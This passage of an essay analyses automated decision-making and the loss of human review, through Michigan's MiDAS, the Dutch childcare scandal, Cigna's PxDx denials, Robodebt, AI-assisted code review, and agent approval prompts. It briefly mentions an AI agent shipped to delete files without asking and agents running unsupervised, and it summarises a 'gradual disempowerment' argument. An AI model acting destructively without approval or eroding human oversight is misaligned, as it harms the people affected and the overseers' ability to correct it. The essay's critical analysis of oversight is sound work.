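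Bovens and Zouridis do not think the old office was better. When a program decides, an official can't reduce a grant because he disapproves of a car. They also cite Groothuis and Svensson (2000), who found that decisions were legally much sounder when an expert system fully supported them. Most errors occurred where the system gave only partial support, because officials relied on it too heavily. If that holds elsewhere, the recommending stage may be worse than full automation, even though it keeps a person in the loop. The finding probably applies best to agencies like these two, which apply detailed if-then rules to thousands of similar cases.

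### Michigan's fraud findings, 2013 to 2015

Michigan's unemployment agency is an example of an office deciding by default that people have done something wrong. In October 2013 it replaced a 30-year-old mainframe with the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS). The goals included better customer service and more accurate data, according to Open Minds' *Audit Of Michigan Integrated Data Automated System* (2017). MiDAS also searched for fraud, and until August 2015 it could issue a finding of fraud without any employee reading the case.

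In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a lawsuit by people MiDAS had accused of fraud, a federal appeals court described how the system worked, taking the plaintiffs' allegations as true at that stage. MiDAS compared claimants' reports with employers' reports and opened a fraud case when the two didn't match. Some false mismatches arose because MiDAS spread a person's earnings evenly over a whole quarter, a method Australia's Robodebt scheme later used.

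Suppose a woman earns $1,300 a week for the first five weeks of a quarter and then loses her job. She claims benefits for the other eight weeks and truthfully reports no earnings. Her employer reports $6,500 for the quarter. Averaged over 13 weeks, that is $500 a week, so she appears to have worked during all eight weeks she claimed benefits.

MiDAS then sent the claimant a questionnaire, usually through an online account on the agency's website. One question asked whether the person had intentionally given false information. If the claimant didn't reply within ten days, the system treated the silence as grounds for finding fraud. Many of these people had stopped receiving benefits months earlier and had no reason to log in. *Auditor General Hits Snyder on Screw-Ups in UI “Robofraud” & Veterans Home*, from the trade union federation Michigan AFL-CIO, complains of messages sent to obscure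 electronic sites, often after a delay of six months or longer. The agency could then demand the benefits back, plus a penalty of up to four times the amount, and collect the money from wages and tax refunds.

A mismatch in earnings can show that somebody's figures are wrong, but fraud requires intent. The program's only evidence of intent was a ticked box or a missing reply. The fault was in a rule that people had written, so reviewers could not have corrected it by working faster.

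The published error rates differ because they cover different sets of cases:

| Fraud findings examined | Share overturned |
| --- | --- |
| Findings that claimants appealed, in the state auditor's February 2016 report | 92% |
| Findings by the computer alone, in a review made public in December 2016 | 93% |
| All 40,195 findings by the computer alone | 85% |
| 22,589 findings in which staff took some part | 44% |

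The 92% comes from Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). It would be weak evidence by itself, because innocent people are more likely to appeal, but the 93% reported by the Associated Press (2017) includes people who never appealed. The last two rows come from the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's completed review, which Robert Charette described in *IEEE Spectrum* (2018). The agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives an interim figure of 47.5% for the cases it had reviewed that year.

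Findings in which staff took part were wrong about half as often as findings by the computer alone. Staff may have received different kinds of cases, so this doesn't prove that they halved the errors. The error rate was still very high with some human involvement, perhaps because staff started from the same false mismatches and unanswered questionnaires.

The agency also shifted part of its volume problem to the courts, where the number of appeals waiting for a judge rose to more than 26,000 in April 2015, according to FOX 17 (2016), a local television station. People who appealed got a hearing, but the auditor found in April 2016 that poor notices had kept some others from appealing in time. According to a later FOX 17 (2016) report on that audit, the agency had promised that employees would double-check the system's findings from autumn 2015 onward.

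### The Dutch childcare-benefit affair

In the Netherlands, tens of thousands of parents had to repay money they should have kept, even though officials took part in individual cases. A risk model, the officials and the law had different roles in the affair, which people often describe as a failure of an algorithm.

The Dutch tax authority paid parents a childcare benefit in advance and checked afterwards whether they had been entitled to it. From 2013 it used a model that learned from past cases to give each application a risk score. Officials manually reviewed the applications with the highest scores. The model only sorted applications and didn't stop or reclaim anyone's benefit by itself. Until 2018 one of its inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. The Dutch Data Protection Authority found in 2020 that this use of citizenship was unlawful and discriminatory. Amnesty International's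 *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) adds that the officials received no explanation of the high scores, so they didn't know what to look for.

Officials also started investigations without the model. In 2014 they stopped the benefits of about 300 families who used a childminding agency in Eindhoven because they suspected fraud at the agency. They had not yet established whether the individual parents had done anything wrong. In other cases they demanded documents that parents had already sent. They also classed many parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, which barred them from repaying in affordable instalments.

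Parents had to pay part of the childcare costs themselves. The tax authority and the courts read the law to mean that parents who couldn't prove they had paid their full share lost the benefit for the whole year, so a small error could leave them with a ruinous debt. In a hypothetical example, childcare costs €10,000, the benefit covers 90%, and the parents can prove payments of only €9,500. A proportional rule would entitle them to €8,550, so they would repay €450. Under the all-or-nothing rule, they would have to repay €9,000.

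The highest administrative court, the Council of State, upheld that reading for years before abandoning it in October 2019. The law also had no general hardship clause until 2020, although Bovens and Zouridis had recommended such clauses for automated agencies in 2002. A parliamentary committee blamed ministers, officials, parliament and the courts in *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice", 2020), and the government resigned in January 2021. By 2025 the authorities had recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

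If officials had picked files at random, different families would have faced the same rule and the same demands for repayment. A proportional rule would have made most of the errors survivable, whether officials or the model selected the files. The model affected who suffered, and that was a serious wrong of its own because it exposed people without Dutch citizenship to a harsh procedure more often.

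### Cigna's signatures

Private insurers have the same volume of files and a direct financial interest in the result. In March 2023 ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna signed denials of some claims in batches. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Cigna's software checked claims against a list, called PxDx, of the diagnoses for which the company would pay for each test or treatment, and marked those that didn't match for denial.

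According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in those two months, which would have taken her about 40 hours at the average rate. Former Cigna doctors told the reporters that they never opened the patients' files.

Automation made it profitable for Cigna to deny small claims that it had usually paid without review. Former executives said that an ordinary denial, with a nurse and a doctor reading the file, could cost a few hundred dollars, so paying small claims had been cheaper. In 2014, Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. It was then paying for every such test without review, and it estimated in a presentation that the change would lead to 17,800 more denials and save $2.4 million a year.

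Alan Muney, the doctor who led the team behind the list, defended it on those grounds. He said it let the insurer cheaply find claims it was entitled to deny, and that manual review would mean hiring many more doctors and adding to the cost of medicine. Cigna's dashboards allowed four minutes for approving an expensive treatment in advance, according to a ProPublica article reposted by PNHP, a doctors' organisation. At that rate, reviewing the 300,000 claims would have taken 20,000 hours, or about 60 doctors working full time for the two months. Those doctors would have cost millions of dollars to check bills of a few hundred dollars each, so Muney has a point about reviewing every claim. That doesn't justify denying the claims unread, because Cigna could have kept paying them.

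Cigna disputed the reporting. Cigna Healthcare (2023) described PxDx as software that matches codes, "not artificial intelligence or an algorithm", and said the process speeds up payment for common, cheap tests. The Cigna Group says doctors can resubmit a denied claim with an updated diagnosis code for automatic payment. According to Becker's Payer Issues' *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report ‘riddled with factual errors’*, the company says the tool covers about 50 services and a physician individually reviews claims with the wrong code, receiving at most 50 at a time. Patients have already had the treatment when claims are reviewed, so a denial affects who pays for it.

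Some of this is a fair correction, because a mistaken code is easy to fix and a bill for a blood test is less serious than a refused operation. But the size of a batch doesn't show how long anyone spends on it. A batch of 50 claims takes one minute at 1.2 seconds each. A patient whose file nobody opened is also in the same position whether or not the software counts as an algorithm.

Patients can appeal, but Cigna estimated in one document that only 5% would. The rest may have accepted a correct denial, or paid a bill they didn't owe because it was less trouble than fighting it, so a low appeal rate doesn't show that the denials were right. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, appealed the denial of a $350 vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld it, saying that van Terheyden had no previously documented deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer found that it had been medically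 necessary, and Cigna paid.

Patients sued Cigna in California in 2023. Cigna argued that its doctors used the software, so a medical director had made each decision, as the insurance plans required. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected this reading in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). It held that a plan promising a medical director's decision can't reasonably be read to let an algorithm decide while the director only "pushes the button".

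The judge assumed the patients' account was true, as courts do at this stage, so the ruling doesn't establish what Cigna's doctors did. Parts of the ruling also favoured Cigna. The company produced unrebutted evidence that three of the six plaintiffs had never had a claim go through PxDx. The court also dismissed all six plaintiffs' claims for unpaid benefits, though it allowed them to try again, as Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025) reports. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) again denied that PxDx is an algorithm.

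By August 2026 two plaintiffs remained and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. In their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides proposed 29 October for the plaintiffs' request to represent other patients. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

### Twice as much code to review

Benefit offices and insurers rarely publish how much their staff read. Software companies record it automatically, because programmers submit each change as a "pull request", which colleagues traditionally check before it joins the main program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling output per engineer with AI tools.

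Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. In the main estimate, AI use accounts for an increase of about 1.5 times, less than the raw doubling. The company's total volume grew 3.1 times, while the number of reviewers grew 1.5 times.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
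| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

People reviewed more pull requests than before, even though the percentages fell. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 in April 2026. Based on the shares, people looked at roughly 89 of the 100 and 211 of the 310. Reviews with a written comment rose from about 39 to 65, in line with the larger number of reviewers. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, and approved twice as many without comment. The number that no person looked at rose from about 11 to 99.

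The pattern fits the arrival-rate model of Romanchuk and Bondar, in which people approve more than they can check, though review at this company declined over months rather than suddenly. The lost review does not seem to have been catching many bad changes. As review declined, the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly instead of rising, and in the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same code.

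This is evidence against the assumption that producing more with less human review lowers quality. The AI tools may have written sound code, or the automated reviewers may have caught what people used to catch. Human reviewers may also never have caught many of the faults that lead to a reversal.

He and colleagues treat the result as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but caution that reversals don't capture security holes, outages or code that becomes hard to maintain. Staff may also have used AI for the safer changes. A steady error rate still means more errors when volume triples. Reversals per developer rose 1.4 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. The company was also an unusually favourable case, with unlimited spending on AI tools and many new projects.

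Less human review also occurs outside that company. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations and finds that people other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, a rate that held steady from early 2024. The rate was typically 8 percentage points lower for AI-assisted pull requests, but this gap disappeared when the analysis weighted by contributor. The gap was much larger among the heaviest automators, which the paper calls fleet operators. People reviewed fewer than 30% of their pull requests, or about 40% when the analysis followed the same active projects over time, compared with about 50% in early 2024.

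*On Autopilot?* (2026) finds that in open-source projects, which accept changes from outsiders, most pull requests written by a person with AI were closed without explicit review. Projects approved AI-assisted pull requests faster from people with little stake in the code than from core members, though one might expect maintainers to check strangers more carefully. The study doesn't show whether the unreviewed changes were trivial.

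### The officials' case for letting go

Some US officials now argue openly that people should leave the loop. Ankur Saini, a technology chief at the Department of Transportation, told a conference that people have to get out of the loop for the most ambitious uses of AI agents, because otherwise "your human will always be your limiting factor". His units include the agency that regulates lorry and bus companies, an industry with some 7 million drivers. The agency handles about 500,000 inspections a year and believes that it misses many fraudulent companies. FedScoop's *DOT considers taking humans out of the AI loop* reports that Saini wants to hand over low-risk steps first, such as asking a company for documents, while keeping the government's standards of proof and explanation.

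His argument is strongest where the alternative to a machine's check is no check. A company that nobody inspects can keep unsafe lorries on the road, and the people they injure never appear in a count of wrongful decisions. An agent that asks every company for its safety records could find some of these lorries, and a mistaken request takes an honest company an hour or two to answer.

But Michigan's questionnaire was also only a request for information. It became dangerous because the system treated a failure to reply as fraud. If an agency automates the request but has a person decide what a missing reply means, it keeps most of the time saving and avoids the worst error.

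In October 2026 Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the Department of Agriculture, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because, after budget cuts, "we just don't have the resources anymore". Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, also reports that Rojas would let agents run alone only with minimal privileges, continuous monitoring and a sound framework for managing risk, and that he wants the country to agree on regulation.

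The staff shortage Rojas describes is a budget problem, and the government chose the budget. That matters to anyone judging the cuts, but he can't hire people with money that Congress and the administration have withheld. His safeguards come from network security. They limit what an agent can reach, which is useful against an intruder, but they wouldn't catch a wrong decision that the agent has permission to make, such as MiDAS's false accusations, which required no special access.

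Other officials disagreed. At the same event as Rojas, Ajay Phogat of Customs and Border Protection supported keeping humans in the loop and said whoever gives a gun to a child remains responsible for the consequences. At Saini's conference, Melody Bell of the Department of Energy said her department would "never take the human being out of the equation". Tiffany Swygert, of the agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid, said its work is too complex for machines to replace people.

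Bell and Swygert were at least partly answering a different question from Saini's. An agency can keep all its staff and still let a program decide most cases, as the Dutch grants office did when it kept people to handle objections. So even if an agency promises never to replace humans, an applicant has little assurance that anyone will read the file.

### A default that helps people

Deciding by default can also help people. Massachusetts offered free health insurance to residents below the poverty line, and for several years it automatically enrolled those who qualified but hadn't picked a plan. Nobody at the state judged whether a particular person would want to be enrolled. The state suspended the practice in 2010, so people it had already found eligible then had to choose a plan themselves.

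*Do Ordeals Work for Selection Markets?* (Shepard and Wagner, 2025) compared enrolment before and after the change. The extra step cut enrolment by 33%, and the people it kept out were disproportionately young, healthy and poor. The comparison is persuasive because the insurance stayed free and only the procedure changed. Under automatic enrolment, though, the state paid for cover that some people would hardly use, and a person placed in a plan might have preferred one with a different doctor.

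Massachusetts and Michigan both let a program act when a person did nothing. People who ignored the letter in Massachusetts got insurance, and could drop or change the plan later, while people who ignored the questionnaire in Michigan got a fraud finding and a debt. An office that can't check every case can still choose which kind of result follows when people don't respond, and it should expect that many won't. If one extra step put off a third of the people who could have had free insurance, Cigna's estimate that only 5% of patients would appeal is easy to believe.

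## Who decides to automate, and what they weigh

In any benefit office, someone decides what happens when a claimant doesn't reply to a letter and whether an official looks at the case first. Different people may make these two choices, and they may not think of either as a decision to automate.

### The people who can take a person out

| Who | What they can change | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
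| Boards and ministers | Budgets, targets and policy | A minister approves a savings plan that leaves no money for reviewers |
| Middle managers | Staffing and quotas | A manager cuts the time for each file from four minutes to one |
| Engineers | The thresholds at which a program acts alone | An engineer lets a program decide when it is 90% sure instead of 95% |
| Suppliers | The default settings of a product | A supplier ships an AI agent that deletes files without asking |
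| Users | Their own approval prompts | A programmer clicks "don't ask again" |

A small technical change can matter as much as a board's decision. Suppose a lender's program decides loan applications when its confidence score is at least 95% and sends the rest to an officer. Out of 1,000 applications, the program decides 700 and officers decide 300. If an engineer lowers the threshold to 90% to clear a backlog, the program decides 880 and officers decide 120. The change takes people out of the loop for 180 applications, and the board may never hear of it.

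These people also weigh different things. A board looks at the wage bill, a manager looks at the backlog, and a supplier considers whether constant interruptions will put customers off. A user mostly wants to finish the job. None of them has to think about the applicant unless they bear some of the consequences of mistakes.

*Do We Have the Knowledge We Need?* (Marx, Maia Avelino and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies decide what to automate more deliberately, by considering how routine a decision is, how bad a mistake would be, how clear the goal is and how many options there are. A machine can check car parts for paint defects, for example, while choosing the site of a new factory should stay at least partly with people. The paper proposes this framework but does not test it. In the framework, an "orchestrator" divides up the work. The orchestrator may itself be an AI, so a company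 could end up leaving the decision about what to automate to a machine as well.

### Formal and real authority

The person who signs off a change often isn't the one who determines it. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the right to decide formal authority and effective control over the decision real authority. They argue that a subordinate can have real authority even though his boss can always overrule him. If she knows much less than he does and their aims roughly agree, she does better to approve his proposal than to pick an alternative blindly.

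Aghion and Tirole show that a boss is more likely to approve proposals without checking them when she has many subordinates or when a decision is urgent, because she has less time to investigate. In their model, this can also help the firm, because a subordinate who expects to be overruled has less reason to look for good projects. The firm therefore does best when the boss has somewhat more subordinates than she can properly supervise. The model counts only the interests of the boss and the subordinate, and leaves out those of other people affected, such as a claimant who loses a benefit because nobody read the proposal.

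Software can come between a boss and the facts in the same way. In *The Chancellor Trap*, Niu (2026) argues that officials can keep the right to sign while control moves to the systems that select their documents and draft their decisions, because approving a polished draft takes much less work than going back to the records. Niu compares this with Tang dynasty China, where court eunuchs started as messengers and came to decide which reports the emperor saw first. The comparison is useful, but the eunuchs had ambitions of their own, whereas a program that ranks files follows settings that somebody chose. Much of the real authority may therefore belong to an engineer or a supplier who has never met the official.

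### How authority affects effort

An organisation that uses both a person and an AI has to give one of them the final say. In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) adapt Aghion and Tirole's model to this choice and ask how hard the person will work.

In the model, the AI finds the organisation's best option with probability E, and otherwise finds nothing. The person learns what the options are worth with probability e, which rises with effort, but effort is tiring. The person gets a benefit b from their own favourite option but only βb from the organisation's best option, where β is between 0 and 1. Whichever of the two doesn't have the final say can still report what it found.

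If the AI has the final say, the person's work matters only when the AI has found nothing. The benefit of extra effort is then

(1 − E) × b.

If the person has the final say, their work always counts. But a person who finds nothing can fall back on the AI's suggestion, which makes failure less costly, so the benefit of extra effort is

(1 − Eβ) × b.

Since β is at most 1, the person works at least as hard with the final say as without it. In both cases the person works less as the AI improves.

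In the following example, which uses invented numbers, the organisation gains 100 from its best option and 90 from the person's favourite. The person values the organisation's best option half as much as their own favourite (β = 0.5). The value of b is 1, and the cost of effort is e²/2.

| AI's success rate | Person's success rate if the AI decides | Value to the organisation | Person's success rate if the person decides | Value to the organisation |
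| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% (no AI) | 100% | 90 | 100% | 90 |
| 40% | 60% | 72 | 80% | 80 |
| 60% | 40% | 74 | 70% | 81 |
| 80% | 20% | 84 | 60% | 86 |
| 95% | 5% | 95 | 53% | 92 |

An AI that succeeds 80% of the time leaves this organisation worse off than having no AI, because the person has largely stopped trying. The AI has to succeed about 90% of the time before it helps, whoever has the final say. Athey and her colleagues conclude that an organisation may sensibly choose a less reliable AI than it could get, or even one whose suggestions the person dislikes, so that the person has a reason to find something better. Marx and colleagues suggest the milder remedy of giving people some tasks that a machine could do, so that they keep their skills.

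The model leaves out wages, so it can't be used to work out when an organisation should dismiss the person altogether. Its basic version also assumes that the AI never gives a confident wrong answer, though real programs do. The paper has no data, so it explains why effort might fall but doesn't measure by how much.

### Approval prompts

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) is a study by Anthropic of how people use its programming agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users.

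Many experienced users had therefore moved from being in the loop to being on it. That may be a sensible use of their attention, since people who see many prompts may stop reading them, like the Citigroup trader with 711 warnings. Monitoring works less well for steps that take effect at once and can't be undone, such as deleting a database. The figures come from Anthropic's study of its own product, and they don't show that experience by itself changes people's behavior, because users who distrust the agent may give up early and leave the trusting ones among the experienced.

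There is less evidence about who in a firm permits agents to act alone. In a McKinsey survey from July 2024, 28% of respondents whose organisations used AI said that the chief executive oversaw its governance, and 17% said the board did. The survey predates the widespread use of agents, and overseeing AI governance is different from approving a particular agent. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, the chief technology officer set a target of doubling output. Programmers and reviewers decided how much code to read, and a target like that can reduce human review without anyone ordering it.

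### The reassuring argument

It might not matter much who makes these choices, if organisations have good reasons to make them well. The argument runs:

1. Organisations automate a decision when doing so improves their results.
2. They observe the results, so they notice if they were wrong.
3. They bear the costs of wrong decisions, so they want to correct them.

All three premises are plausible for the paint inspection. The factory wastes good parts if the machine rejects them, and customers complain if it passes bad ones. The manager can see both problems and has good reason to bring back an inspector. Each premise is weaker in benefits, insurance and lending.

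**The choice to automate decisions doesn't prove that they improved.** A manager can gain from automation that harms the organisation, for example by meeting this year's savings target and moving to another job before the complaints arrive. Even people who decide only for themselves may give up some accuracy, which can be reasonable because human input takes time. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, show that people will delegate some decisions to machines even when human input would make those decisions better.

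Organizations that automate decisions see only some of the results. Lenders can't see whether the applicants they refused would have repaid, and appeals reveal only some of an agency's mistakes. Niu compared countries between 2016 and 2024 and found that those with more capable, more digital administrations had fewer publicly recorded AI failures, after adjusting for the growth of their AI industries. Niu suggests that such administrations deal with failures before the public sees them. They may also have fewer failures, and the data can't separate the two explanations.

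Knight Capital paid for its own faulty software, but the prospect of losing money didn't prevent the mistake. Often, much of the loss falls on others. Allen (2020), in *Driverless Finance*, points out that a financial crisis made worse by trading algorithms would harm "bystanders", including people who lose their jobs. She says her article covers the dangers and leaves the benefits to others. No crisis had yet tested the newer automated businesses when she wrote it, but her point about who would be harmed doesn't depend on how likely a crisis is.

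### A review that costs four dollars

Suppose an agency pays 4 dollars to have a person review each decision. Without the review, wrongful decisions rise from 2% to 3%. Each wrongful decision costs the agency 50 dollars in correspondence and corrections, and costs the affected person 1,000 dollars. For every 100 decisions:

| | With review | Without review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost of reviewing | $400 | $0 |
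| Wrongful decisions | 2 | 3 |
| Their cost to the agency | $100 | $150 |
| **Agency's total** | **$500** | **$150** |
| Their cost to the people affected | $2,000 | $3,000 |
| **Total for everyone** | **$2,500** | **$3,150** |

The agency saves $350 by dropping the review, but the total cost rises by $650. A careful, honest and well-informed accountant would still recommend dropping it if they looked only at the agency's own budget.

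If the agency is liable to each wronged person for the full $1,000, keeping the review is cheaper than removing it. For every 100 decisions, the review prevents one wrongful decision and costs $400, of which the agency already recovers $50. The agency therefore saves money by keeping the review as long as it expects to pay more than $350 for each wrongful decision.

If few wronged people claim compensation, the payments must be large to deter an agency from dropping human review. Cigna estimated that 5% of patients would appeal. If 5% of wronged people claim and each receives $1,000, the agency expects to pay only $50 per wrongful decision and still gains by dropping the review. Each successful claimant would have to receive more than $7,000 to change the agency's choice. A regulator could instead check a random sample of decisions, estimate the total number of errors, and charge the agency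 for all of them, whether or not anyone complained.

The result depends heavily on how many errors the review catches. If dropping it raised wrongful decisions only from 2% to 2.2%, the extra harm would be $210 per 100 decisions, and the review would not be worth its $400 cost. The break-even point is a rise of about 0.38 percentage points. An agency that has never measured its error rate can't know whether its review is worth the money.

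The example also assumes that errors cost the agency something. But when the agency bills someone for a debt they don't owe and they pay it, the agency gains money, and its accounts show the error as a saving.

### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019 the Australian government ran a very large scheme that used tax records to claim back welfare payments people had supposedly received by under-reporting their earnings. A public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), later examined who had made which decisions.

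The Department of Human Services had compared tax and welfare records for years. When the records didn't match, a compliance officer read the file, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. Officers handled about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies. According to the Commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the new plan covered 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, which would have taken officers 43 years at the old rate.

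Employees of the department devised the scheme, and a departmental minute set out its main features in June 2014, the Law Society Journal reports. The government had made debt recovery a priority. Scott Morrison, who became Minister for Social Services soon afterwards, said he planned to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat".

The scheme was supposed to provide most of the A$1.7 billion that its budget package would save over five years. The estimate was based on treating every mismatch as a likely debt. But a mismatch doesn't prove an overpayment, and most of the money had probably already come from the files that officers had reviewed.

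The savings also depended on taking officers out of the process. If a recipient didn't explain a mismatch online, the system averaged the earnings the employer had reported, as Michigan's system did, and calculated a debt from the result. Designers left the compliance team's phone number off the letters so that people would use the website. Only about 40% of recipients had made contact in the 2015 pilots, so the department could have expected averaging to apply to most recipients. By 27 January 2017 the online system had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those it had processed.

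Australian law bases benefits on what a person actually earned each fortnight. In late 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. A document sent to ministers in February 2015 said the scheme would need new legislation. Morrison signed it on 20 February, agreeing that the two departments should work on the necessary changes. By 3 March a new version of the proposal said no legislation was required, and it didn't mention averaging. A Cabinet committee approved this version on 25 March. It was part of one of 51 budget proposals from the social services portfolio, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026).

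This closely fits Aghion and Tirole's account. Cabinet had formal authority, but it had many proposals and little time, and the people who drafted the text had much of the real authority. Their model assumes that subordinates either report what they know or keep quiet, but in this case somebody misled the people deciding. The anti-corruption commission found that Mark Withnell, a senior manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled officials at Social Services while they prepared the proposal. It cleared Morrison of corrupt conduct. The Royal Commission had criticised him for not making sure Cabinet was properly informed, a criticism he rejected.

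The government had several chances to see the problems. In December 2016 the main council of welfare charities told the minister that averaging produced wrong debts. Tribunal members repeatedly cancelled debts because averaging couldn't prove them. The department corrected those cases but kept averaging, and the tribunal didn't publish the decisions. In August 2018 an outside law firm advised in a draft that the method was unlawful, but nobody had the draft finalised or acted on it.

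The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, might have stopped the scheme in 2017. Instead his report found that it was lawful, and ministers cited the report for years. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman's investigation. The Commission made findings of corruption against her and another official on the balance of probabilities. It referred neither for prosecution because key admissions can't be used in a criminal court.

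The scheme stopped using averaging in November 2019, after the government's Solicitor-General advised that averages alone couldn't prove a debt. The government then refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people, or nearly A$2,000 each on average, and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. InQueensland (2023) reports that the scheme, after several extensions, was meant to save A$4.7 billion. It saved A$406 million and cost about A$971 million.

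The government settled a class action in November 2020 for A$112 million in compensation, on top of the refunds and cancelled debts. In September 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million, subject to court approval, after victims appealed using evidence the Royal Commission had uncovered.

The government eventually paid much of the cost, but too late to affect the choice in 2015. Taxpayers provided the money, and by then most of the ministers and officials who had made the decisions had changed jobs. Liability works as it does in the four-dollar example only if the person who chooses to drop the review expects to bear the cost.

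IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the Royal Commission's conclusion that "removing the human element" was a key factor in the harm. This explains the scale of the harm, and why it reached people who could have explained a mismatch to an officer in two minutes. But the rule itself was at fault, as in Michigan. In the 2015 pilot, staff processed cases by hand and still relied on employers' figures when a recipient didn't reply. If officers had stayed in the loop with the same instructions, the department would probably still have raised unlawful debts, but more slowly.

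The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that every new budget proposal state whether it needs a change in the law, and that officials attach any legal advice on the question. Attaching the advice is the more useful requirement, because the 2015 proposal included a statement about legislation that was false. The Commission also wanted officials to record the assumptions and data behind promised savings, so that the finance department could test them. The anti-corruption commission says the government has since carried out the recommendations on the budget process. On automated decisions more generally, the government said only that it would consider a new legal framework and an auditing body, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*.

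### When competition makes the choice

Some people wanted Robodebt, but *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that competition can remove people from decisions even if nobody wants it to. Companies and states serve people's interests partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over this work, an organisation that keeps people in its decisions becomes slower and more expensive to run than its rivals, so it either removes them too or shrinks. People then lose influence over the economy and the state at the same time, and each loss makes the other harder to reverse.

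The four-dollar review shows how the first step could work. Suppose two insurers have the costs in the table, and one drops the review. Its costs fall by $3.50 per decision, and it cuts its price by that amount. Its customers now face an extra 1% chance of losing $1,000, an expected loss of $10, so they would pay for the review if they could see the difference. But they see only the price, so the other insurer loses customers until it drops the review too, even though almost all customers would have preferred to keep it.

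The speed race between trading firms has the same structure, so the mechanism does occur in practice. But it works only if customers cannot judge quality, the insurer escapes most of the cost of its errors, and no authority imposes the same rule on everyone. A law that required both insurers to keep the review, or to pay for their mistakes, would remove the advantage of dropping it. Competition can also favour keeping human reviewers, because an insurer with a reputation for unfair refusals may lose employers' business, and one that catches more errors may save money.

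In response to the point about laws, Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments make such rules partly because they depend on citizens, and may become less willing to do so as that dependence weakens. Their claim concerns a future in which AI does most of the work, and they support it with reasoning and historical comparison, not measurement. It is harder to apply to the present. Few of the British financial firms surveyed in 2026 had given agents broad autonomy, although they compete fiercely. Competition may force some managers to automate, but the Australian welfare agency had no competitors. Robodebt's designers removed the officers because a budget forecast depended on it.

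## Decision quality with and without a human reviewer

The four-dollar review prevented one wrongful decision in every 100 and never caused one. Real reviewers also overturn correct decisions, so an organisation that drops them may make more errors or fewer. To find out which, it needs to define a good decision and know how the machine would have done alone.

### What counts as a good decision

Decision quality is how well decisions meet their stated purpose, taking into account how often each kind of error occurs, how much harm it does and who is harmed. A single accuracy figure leaves out most of this. If one benefit claim in 100 is fraudulent, a program that labels every claim legitimate is 99% accurate but detects no fraud.

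Suppose two programs each decide 1,000 loan applications and each make 50 mistakes. The lender loses £2,000 on a loan that goes bad and £300 in profit when it refuses a good applicant, who loses £1,500. (All these numbers are invented.)

| | Program A | Program B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Good applicants refused | 40 | 10 |
| Bad loans granted | 10 | 40 |
| Cost to the lender | £32,000 | £83,000 |
| Cost to refused applicants | £60,000 | £15,000 |
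| Total | £92,000 | £98,000 |

Both programs are 95% accurate, but the lender would much prefer A and good applicants would much prefer B. The totals are close enough that a small change in the assumptions reverses their order. If a wrongful refusal costs the applicant £2,000, B becomes cheaper overall, at £103,000 against £112,000.

Consistency is also part of quality. The economist Sendhil Mullainathan describes a US criminal justice system in which different judges treat the same type of defendant very differently, and the same judge varies from day to day. Behavioural scientists call this variation noise. A program with fixed rules removes it, since the same file always gets the same answer. A language model rented from a supplier may be less consistent. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), an experiment on checking AI for public services, repeated some runs about five months later under a model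 name that the supplier could have switched to a newer version, so its results can't separate the effect of the experiment's settings from changes over time. Consistency doesn't help when the rule is wrong, as it was when Michigan and Australia averaged people's earnings.

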